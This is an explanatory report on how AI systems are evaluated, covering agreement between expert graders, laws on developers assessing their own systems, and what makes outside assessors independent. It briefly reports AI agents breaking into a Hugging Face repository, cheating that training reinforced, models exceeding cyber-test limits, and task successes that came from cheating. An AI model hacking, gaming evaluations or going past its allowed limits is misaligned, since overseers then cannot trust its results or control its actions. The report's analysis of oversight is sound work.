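Kappa doesn't show which expert is stricter. Suppose the first expert had flagged all ten of the disputed answers and the second had flagged none. Kappa would barely change, at 0.62. But the first expert would consider 80 percent of the answers clean and the second 90 percent. If the pass mark were 90 percent, the verdict would depend on which expert the service had picked. An operator should compare how often each expert flags answers as well as calculating kappa.

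High agreement doesn't prove the experts are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake. Low agreement may also result from unclear rules. If two careful experts disagree about whether "ask your doctor" is a sufficient warning, the service needs a clearer rule more than it needs new experts.

### Can software keep the experts' standard?

Expert time is expensive, so it would help if software could learn to grade like experts. Goldfarb and colleagues, who all work with the company Forum AI, tried to teach software to grade answers about the news this way. Candidates for their expert panels first worked through cases that the company had already scored, along with some ambiguous ones. The company looked for careful reasoning and did not require candidates to match its scores.

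The team then asked senior experts to judge real AI answers and explain their reasoning, and turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team adjusted an automated grader to match these labels as closely as possible, then tested the grader on answers they had set aside.

The experts and the grader classified each source an answer cited by type, such as scholarly or journalistic, and by whether a state controlled it. They also judged whether each answer was politically neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. The team measured agreement between two experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and aimed for at least 0.67. The pharmacy experts in the table above would miss this target, with an alpha of 0.61.

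The team scored the grader with F1, which combines the share of the grader's labels that are correct with the share of the experts' labels that it reproduces. The target was a score above 0.70. The table shows two versions of F1, one that gives common categories more weight and one that counts every category equally.

| Judgement | Agreement between experts: alpha (95% interval) | Grader: weighted F1 | Grader: equal-weight F1 |
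|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled source | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The experts narrowly missed the target on political lean. Only the type of source has an interval entirely above 0.67, so a larger sample could change the results for the other three.

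Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the grader reproduces the experts' consensus about as well as experts agree with one another. Their published results don't quite establish this, because they give the experts' agreement as alpha and the grader's performance as F1, which are different scales. If the first pharmacy expert's labels count as correct, the second scores a weighted F1 of 0.90, despite an alpha of only 0.61. A grader that called every answer clean would score 0.78, above the target of 0.70. Its equal-weight score would be only 0.46, and the news grader scores well above that on every judgement, so it has clearly learned something from the experts. Comparing it with them properly would also require its alpha.

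The results are weaker for whole answers. The team combined the ratings of each answer's sources into an overall sourcing score from 0 to 100. The grader's ranking of the answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The grader's scores differed from the experts' by 12.8 points on average. A testing service could reasonably use such a grader to pick out doubtful sources, but it shouldn't let the grader decide which of two chatbots has better sourcing overall.

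Expert guidance seemed to help. The team asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build graders from a short description of the task. The expert-guided grader agreed with the experts on bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's grader and 0.03 for Claude Code's. But the agents had no expert labels and only one round of revision, while the team repeatedly refined its own grader against expert labels. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the written standards rather than the labels or the extra work. The team calls the comparison preliminary and plans further experiments to isolate the effect of the experts' input.

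Forum AI argues in its paper that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, but it also recruited the experts, built the grader and then tested it. An outside group could check the result by having a new panel label new answers. This would also help show whether equally qualified experts would have set a different standard, which the team leaves open.

The team has not yet reported results for factual accuracy, which matters most for the pharmacy chatbot. A service that wanted a grader for medicines would need pharmacists to write new standards and label new answers. It would also have to keep seeding cases once the grader was in use, because advice about a drug can change while the grader still applies the old rule.

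## When does the law accept a developer's own assessment?

The law often doesn't require a company to use an outside tester or a panel of experts, though a customer may require one or the company may choose one out of caution. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues found that self-assessment was the most common arrangement in the rules of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and the largest jurisdictions also accept it for most systems.

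### A count of 136 provisions

The researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and government guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it. National strategies and unpassed bills could qualify as well as laws, but defence and national security were out of scope. The researchers counted a provision on evaluation or verification only if it specified who should measure or check what. For example, they did not count a duty to hold an annual audit if the provision didn't specify what the auditor should examine.

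This left 136 provisions. For each one, the team recorded the kind of test, its timing, who performs it and whether that person is independent of the party being evaluated. The team labelled 90 provisions as self-assessment and 30 as allowing an independent third party. Some have both labels because they let the company choose. At most 30 can have both, so at least 60 allow self-assessment but not assessment by an independent third party.

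These numbers measure how much governments have written about evaluation, not how strict they are. New South Wales alone supplied 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those six oblige the developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act. Most of the 90 therefore advise companies on how to check themselves, or would require it if a bill passed. The team did not observe whether anyone complies. The paper's text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions with no evaluation provisions, but its summary table shows some there.

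Independent assessors usually become involved after development, at certification or conformity assessment, and often under rules first written for another field. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, which is how banks already manage other suppliers.

The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, has the most explicit certification scheme in the study. Its data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certification bodies, and a 2026 framework extends that power to AI. The zone's 2023 data protection regulations ban certain commercial uses of AI unless the system meets conditions, including one on retaining control of it. Accredited bodies check those conditions, and the framework adds no safety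 requirements of its own. Using the commissioner's existing powers meant Dubai didn't have to create a new regulator. The drawback is that the certificate has the same limits as data protection law, so a chatbot could handle personal data properly, get certified and still give bad medical advice.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it lets most providers of high-risk systems do their own assessment, under a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management and technical documents against the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated under EU law.

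The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards, and otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
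| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, with an extra condition for self-assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The extra condition for products concerns harmonised standards, which are European technical standards recognised by the Commission. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows these standards assess its own product instead of using a notified body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards, or similar specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amendment makes clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself require an outside assessment. But the AI standards are late, and without them a manufacturer that could otherwise assess itself will still need a notified body.

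If the pharmacy chatbot's maker sells it as a tool for recommending treatment, it may count as a medical device, and most medical software of that kind needs assessment by a notified body. If it only answers general questions about medicines, it is probably not high-risk, in which case the Act does not require a conformity assessment.

Some providers can also decide for themselves that their system isn't high-risk, in which case they may not have to assess whether it meets the high-risk requirements. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, but the provider of a program that only converts job applications into a standard format may conclude that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

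Another gap is that a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

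To increase the supply of assessors, the EU lets notified bodies that already work under product laws assess the AI in those products, if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each designation covers particular types of AI, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including agents. This should stop a body that knows only image analysis from certifying a chatbot.

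Separate rules apply to companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it. Under the regulation, the Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body, which the provider pays directly, although Schwab and colleagues describe the office as doing the work itself. These rules will mostly affect biometric systems, because the regulation excludes AI in regulated products from this part of the office's remit.

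### The Code of Practice and external evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, but does not require them to involve outsiders. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Systemic risks is the Act's term for large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control.

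The code lets a developer skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the developer shows that its model is at least as safe as another model that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search and judges the candidates, so a half-hearted search could leave it with only its own tests unless the AI Office objects.

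Signatories also have duties after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to evaluators. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test the model and publish in good faith. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as handling sensitive data responsibly and not using their findings to coerce the company.

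A developer can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but the Digital Omnibus confirms that following it does not create a presumption of compliance. A developer can also refuse to sign the code and show compliance in another way, as Meta chose to do in 2025. External evaluation is therefore expected of signatories but optional for other developers. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

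### China's choice of assessor

In China, a generative AI service offered to the public needs a security assessment if it could shape opinion or mobilise people, and it must file with the internet regulator. The provider can do the assessment itself or commission an outside body, under 2018 rules that the 2023 measures on generative AI build on. The small Shanghai company in the first section could therefore use its own staff or the city's testing platform.

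Chinese providers have less freedom in assessing themselves than most others do. The national standard GB/T 45654 sets sample sizes and pass marks, while the great majority of provisions in the study by Schwab and colleagues name a test without defining what counts as passing. Chinese authorities also review the provider's report and can inspect the company.

The provider still has a lot of influence over the result, because it can write a question bank that meets every minimum in the standard but doesn't test its chatbot's known weaknesses. The three-layer system that Li Yangchun described would add an outside check, but the law does not require it.

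### The voluntary framework in the United States

The American federal government invites developers to have their most advanced models tested but does not require it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order also called for a testing framework, which the White House finished by its deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyber attacks. A company that takes part would therefore still have to assess most other dangers itself or find another tester.

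Little else about the framework is public. The White House announced on 3 August that it was complete but did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). SiliconANGLE reported on 3 August that the White House had invited AI companies to review the framework (*White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026), so the companies whose models the government wants to test may know more about the rules than the public does. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

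Some of this secrecy is reasonable, for the same reasons that other testers withhold questions and attack methods. But the government could keep the tests themselves secret and still publish the kinds of ability it tests, who runs the tests and what happens after a worrying result. Until it does, a customer who hears that a model has "been through the federal framework" can't tell what that means.

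The government's own testers also appear to have come under political pressure. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

California, where most of the leading American developers are based, relies on disclosure. Its Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but the governor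 vetoed it in 2024.

New York City lets employers use certain automated tools to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. The duty falls on the employer, and the audit doesn't cover security.

### The Paris Call

Governments have also tried to use international agreements to get developers to accept outside testing. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

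The phrase "where appropriate" does not specify who decides. If the developer decides, it can judge its own assessment sufficient and still keep its promise. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits that would narrow this choice. Its promise of shared alerts about serious incidents may be more useful, because companies could act on an alert without first agreeing on who should test what. The testing promise probably changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had agreements with government testers since 2024.

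### Why lawmakers allow it, and the replies

Cost is the most obvious reason for the law to accept a developer's own assessment. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000, and that verifying its compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, or about 2 to 4 percent. Many companies can afford this, but a small firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost, and the estimate predates today's chatbots. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by subsidising outside tests, or by letting every company assess itself and checking only some of them.

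Checking a sample of self-assessments works only if getting caught with a false one is expensive. Suppose a start-up with a turnover of €2 million saves €20,000 by skipping a proper assessment. For small companies, the AI Act caps most fines at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so this start-up would pay at most €60,000. If the fine were the only deterrent, the authorities would have to catch more than one in three such companies to make cheating unprofitable on average. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined €30 million, so any chance of getting caught above one in 1,500 would outweigh the same saving.

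Authorities can deter violations by ordering a system off the market as well as by issuing fines. But the cap on fines makes spot checks the weakest deterrent for small companies, which also have the best case for avoiding the cost of an outside assessment. Cheap public testing, like Shanghai's platform, would help them more than a mandatory private audit or the threat of a fine.

Speed is another reason. A developer can test its model every night, while an outside assessor needs a contract, access and time to learn how the system works. This is a good argument for letting companies release small updates based on their own tests. The argument is weaker for a major new model, because a few weeks of outside testing are short compared with the time it took to develop.

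The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, even though most providers of those systems can assess themselves. Its stated reasons were that standards, other guidance and national authorities were not ready, which risked a significant increase in costs. Companies assessing their own systems need clear requirements to check against, just as outside assessors do.

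The shortage of qualified assessors is probably the best reason for caution about requiring outside assessments. When drafting the AI Act, the Commission argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. If a law requires an outside assessment before enough assessors exist, good products have to wait, or hurried assessors approve bad ones. The EU has had this problem with medical devices. Too few notified bodies were ready for its stricter rules, and in 2023 lawmakers extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028 to avoid shortages.

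Few people will train as assessors if no law or customer requires their work. A government can address both the shortage of assessors and the lack of demand for them by announcing a requirement for outside assessment several years ahead and applying it first to the most dangerous systems. The EU has done part of this by setting dates and letting existing notified bodies begin. But for most listed uses it has set no date for moving from internal control to outside assessment, so an assessor who invests in judging hiring tools can't rely on the law to create demand.

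The developer knows its own system best. It has the training data, the records of earlier versions and the engineers who can explain an odd result. An outsider may spend weeks learning what the developer's staff already know and still miss something those staff would have noticed.

This argument applies much less to companies that use a model somebody else built. In the study by Schwab and colleagues, 43 evaluation provisions apply to such deployers and 40 to providers, and self-assessment is the default for both. A pharmacy that assesses a chatbot it has bought knows its customers and medicines well but may know almost nothing about the model's training data or how the model behaved in earlier tests. An experienced outside tester could easily understand the model better than the pharmacy does.

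A developer that knows its system well may still not want to look for certain problems or report them. Lawmakers can require the developer to test the system, keep records and answer an outside assessor's questions, which uses its knowledge without relying entirely on its judgement. The assessor could then rerun a few of the tests and add some of its own. This costs less than a complete outside assessment, and a developer that knows someone will check its records has a reason to keep them accurate.

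## What makes an outside assessor independent?

A check on a developer's records only works if the assessor will report what they find. An assessor from a separate organisation may still hold back if the developer controls something the assessment depends on. It therefore helps to judge independence by asking who picks the assessor, who pays, who sets the assessment questions, who owns the equipment, who may publish the results, and who can end the work.

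The answers can differ within a single assessment. After its agents broke into the Hugging Face repository, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with two research non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI analysed that itself and found that cheating had increased during a training run and that training had then reinforced it. Readers therefore have an outside account of what the agents did but must rely on OpenAI for the cause.

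### Why it matters who pays

Suppose a tester finds that the pharmacy chatbot gives dangerous advice, and knows that the maker will take its business elsewhere if this appears in the report. Call the value of that future business V. If the tester softens the report, there is some chance p that the truth comes out, and the tester then suffers a loss L in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. As far as money goes, honesty is the better choice when:

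p × L > V

If the maker would pay €50,000 a year for another five years, V is €250,000. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the tester must stand to lose more than €2.5 million, which may be more than a small firm is worth.

If exposure would destroy the tester's business, L is the value of all that business and V is the value of the part that comes from one client. Honesty is then more profitable when the chance of exposure is greater than that client's share of the total. A 20 percent chance is enough if the client provides a tenth of the revenue, but not if it provides half.

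In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They suspect that auditors of frontier developers would struggle to stay below these limits because there are so few developers. A firm with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15 percent.

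Money isn't the only thing that influences people's decisions, and a client may stay after a bad report. But a tester can usually soften a report without lying, and is very unlikely to be caught choosing a milder word or skipping a further round of attacks.

One common safeguard is to pay the same fee whatever the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. This policy stops a developer from buying a good verdict directly, but it doesn't change how much an assessor stands to gain from being hired again.

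An assessor can depend on developers for future access as well as future income. Donations fund METR, but developers have given it free access to their models, and it needs their cooperation to test the next ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the organization's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed the pilot assessment behind the report.

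### Who could pay instead?

Non-profit assessors differ on whether to take money from AI developers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, charges developers because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies, and offers discounts to non-profits and public bodies, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI does accept free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it isn't fully independent of them either.

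Assessors funded by donations don't depend on a developer for their next contract, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable and too small to support large-scale assessment. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help set up. An assessor's income would then depend much less on pleasing any one developer. As a group, developers might still prefer lenient assessors, though each would also want its rivals examined strictly. The fund would be easier to trust if its board included outsiders.

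Brundage has also suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", which economists have tried in a different form with pollution auditors in India. If a regulator assigns the tester, the pharmacy chatbot's maker still pays but can't punish a bad report by hiring someone else next year, so V falls close to zero. But the regulator may assign a tester who knows little about medicines, a problem that also arises when expert panels are drawn at random.

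An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will create much more demand for auditors without clearly changing who chooses them. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. According to MINT Research, the developer commissions the audit, which suggests that the developer also picks and pays the auditor.

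### Safeguards for auditors of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes audits that would cover a developer's models and its whole organisation, including its security and internal use of AI. Auditors would use confidential information to check the developer's claims and compare its practices with outside standards. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial and advisory ties to developers in public registers, that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

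They also recommend a cooling-off period for people who move in either direction between a developer and an auditor. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a personal reason to please it, however the audit firm gets paid. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, someone who recently worked for the developer could subcontract on a narrow technical question without leading the audit.

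Developers and assessors now usually negotiate each contract privately, and the public sometimes doesn't learn the assessor's name. A developer can therefore look for an assessor who will accept a narrow scope or a long list of things to keep secret. Developers would gain less from doing this if every assessor worked under the same standard contract terms on access, reporting and independence.

Other proposals would make dishonesty riskier for auditors. They would have to document their methods well enough for others to repeat them, so misconduct would be more likely to be exposed. A non-profit overseer, modelled on the body the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want a lead auditor to sign the findings personally, since this has improved results in financial auditing.

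They are less definite about payment. They say research into alternatives to payment by the audited company is urgent, and call for progress by the end of 2026. In August, Brundage was still discussing two ideas, pooled funding and a rule that the company pays the auditor but doesn't select it.

All these measures address the risk that an auditor knows the truth but might not report it. An honest auditor can also be fooled, and the paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how well an audit protects against this. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper describes this level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. This is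 the near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-1, a developer might be able to hide a bad result even from an honest auditor, so a customer who hears that a model has passed an independent audit should also ask at which level.

### The minimum conditions in AEF-1

Evaluators have written a shorter list of conditions that a single evaluation should meet. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce led the work on this standard, AEF-1, and the forum updated the first version on 4 December 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and Brundage and colleagues set out its main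 conditions:

- The evaluator can put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can also examine its internal workings.
- The evaluator has enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
- There is enough time for a thorough assessment.
- The evaluator decides the scope and methods and how to present the results.
- Payment does not depend on the results.
- The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

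If the pharmacy chatbot's maker gave a tester two days and a list of approved questions, the result would not count as independent under these conditions. But the maker could choose the tester, pay the fee and hint at more work next year without breaking any of them. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, so a customer may reasonably want more.

Evaluators also wrote the standard for their own profession. Stosz helped write both that standard and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

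### Who may publish, and who can stop the work?

OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, the assessor's work and the terms of the contract both count as OpenAI's confidential information. An assessor needs written approval before publishing and may use the work only for non-commercial purposes such as research. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

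A developer has good reasons to check a report for trade secrets and mistakes. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's right of refusal to those grounds, so the company could block an accurate but embarrassing report. It's impossible to tell from the published reports whether this has happened. An approval clause also fits poorly with AEF-1's condition that evaluators decide how to present their results. A contract could solve this by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and sending disputes to an arbitrator.

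METR kept more control in its pilot. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor edits in response. But it had already removed some details that supported its main claims, and did not always mention this in its published statements about redactions. It also gave companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without public notice. If so, readers can't tell whether a company with worrying results dropped out.

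Researchers who test a model without a contract can publish what they like, but the developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for legal protection for this work. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to good-faith research that follows established practices.

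The owner of the equipment can also influence the result. A developer that runs a test on its own servers may see the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to fully trust if the evaluator lacks privacy. In August 2026, AVERI and Google reported a test of a Gemini model that used encryption to keep AVERI's questions secret from Google. The test still ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the evidence that the setup was secure. AVERI graded the answers but gave its report to Google in confidence, and neither published a score.

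### Control over design and control over infrastructure

An evaluator can have complete freedom to design a test but no means of running it. Adan and colleagues built their framework around this problem. It separates design authority (deciding which harms to test for, which tasks to use and how to score them) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models). They then consider the terms of access, whether the resources are adequate, and how much independence the evaluator has as a result.

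They also distinguish design authority over a test's content from design authority over its framework. A pharmacist who writes 50 questions about painkillers contributes content, but has no authority over the framework if somebody else has already decided what counts as a dangerous answer.

The researchers applied these ideas to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They had started with more than 200 possible sources and examined 47 closely. Ten of the projects tested models or benchmarks, and the other two reviewed existing evaluation methods or evidence. Three researchers each classified every project separately, then settled their disagreements.

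| Arrangement | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | 4 | Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal scans to a team in Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | African team | Outsiders, or none used | 5 | AfroBench tested models in 64 African languages, using credits from two providers |
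| Constrained independence | African team | African team, fully or partly | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator | 0 | The EU AI Office ran tests designed by others in a joint exercise |

Only Sunbird's project and SAfriSenti, a South African study of how well models detect sentiment in text, reached high independence. Their teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure, while teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. The Barcelona study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so more computing power would not always have helped. The African hospitals lacked authority over the evaluation, as well as the expertise and institutional support to run it.

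To find out whether poverty alone explained this pattern, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that the international network of government AI institutes held between November 2024 and July 2025. The network had ten institutes, and the United States missed the last test, which left 29 records of what an institute did in a test. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

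In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July, their role had grown to creating new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own tools. Money alone doesn't explain why Kenya has no documented runs of its own, since Canada, a much richer country, has none either.

The division of work may affect accuracy. In the July exercise, automatic grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people most likely to notice a bad judgement in Kiswahili had little control over the grader, though the records don't show that the lead institutes' control caused the lower reliability.

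Part of the main finding is true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without infrastructure could hardly score well. They also classify a foundation's grant as the team's own resource, but a company's free credits as only partly its own, because the company can withdraw credits at will, while a grant is secure for its term. Over a longer period, Sunbird depends on its funder too, which makes its high rating harder to defend.

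All the evidence comes from documents, which may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Canada may have chosen not to run models. The twelve projects aren't a representative sample, and they include Kenya's work in two of the joint exercises, so the two sets of results overlap. Some teams, such as the South African company Lelapa AI, were also testing their own models. The framework can show that Lelapa controlled its own test, but a customer would still want an assessment from someone who hadn't built the model.

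The distinction between design and infrastructure is also useful outside Africa. A tester in London may write excellent questions for the pharmacy chatbot but reach it only through an account that the maker can close. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also want developers to offer access for several years at a time, so that evaluators can test new versions without asking again.

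### The developers' position

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members develop frontier models, considers outside assessments a useful complement to internal safety work, but not a replacement for it. Developers' own teams know their systems best, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and the quality of their methods varies. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply, and give them only the information they need.

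The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's tests, for example by repeating some of them or judging whether a biology exam measures the ability to make a weapon. In robustness work, they use their own methods or attack the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment, which remains a self-assessment.

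The two sides disagree most clearly about assessments by internal staff. The Forum allows open-ended assessments by employees who are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for testing and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reject this as a basis for credible assurance, even if an internal audit team has some independence from the product teams. Employees depend on the company for their salaries and careers, so the inequality is harder for them to satisfy than for an outside firm with many clients.

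Security is one of the developers' better arguments for being selective about outside testers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cyber test. Some of these tests use models with weaker safeguards, so a careless tester could do real damage. But OpenAI's own test environment had failed weeks earlier. The incidents are a good reason to set security requirements for everyone who runs such tests, inside or outside the company.

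Developers also worry that outsiders will test their models badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators state exactly what claim they are testing, how they set up the test and how they checked for distortions. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. They also depend on how many tokens, or chunks of text, the model is allowed to process. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million in one cyber test, performance improved by up to 59 percent.

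Another example in the playbook involves METR, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. Such examples support OpenAI's call for careful reporting. They also show how much an assessor's judgement can change the result, which makes the choice of assessor more important.

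The playbook doesn't address who should choose or pay evaluators, and some of its advice gives OpenAI influence over the test. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable for measuring what OpenAI's customers will experience. OpenAI also suggests that Codex could be a common harness for comparing coding agents. This is more awkward because Codex may work best with OpenAI's models. Anyone can inspect Codex's code, but an evaluator should still repeat the comparison with another harness.

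Critics reply that an assessment can be competent without the developer being in charge. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to define their own measures and widen the scope if they find a problem. A developer could still explain its model, suggest better settings and correct factual errors.

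*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that developers should give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on several companies' models and publish the results but not the questions. This would use developers' expertise while giving them less control, and it would make the companies easier to compare. However, because developers would still have designed the tests, the outside organisations could inherit the developers' blind spots.

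The developers' arguments are good reasons to set standards of skill and security and to let internal teams do most of the routine testing, but much weaker reasons to let a developer choose its own assessor or veto the report.

### When the assessor answers to a government

A public testing body that doesn't need fees from developers has less to fear from displeasing them. But if a minister can cut its budget or replace its director, it depends on the government's goodwill instead, and may be tempted to soften findings that would embarrass the government. The body would be easier to trust if its director had a fixed term and its budget were set several years in advance.

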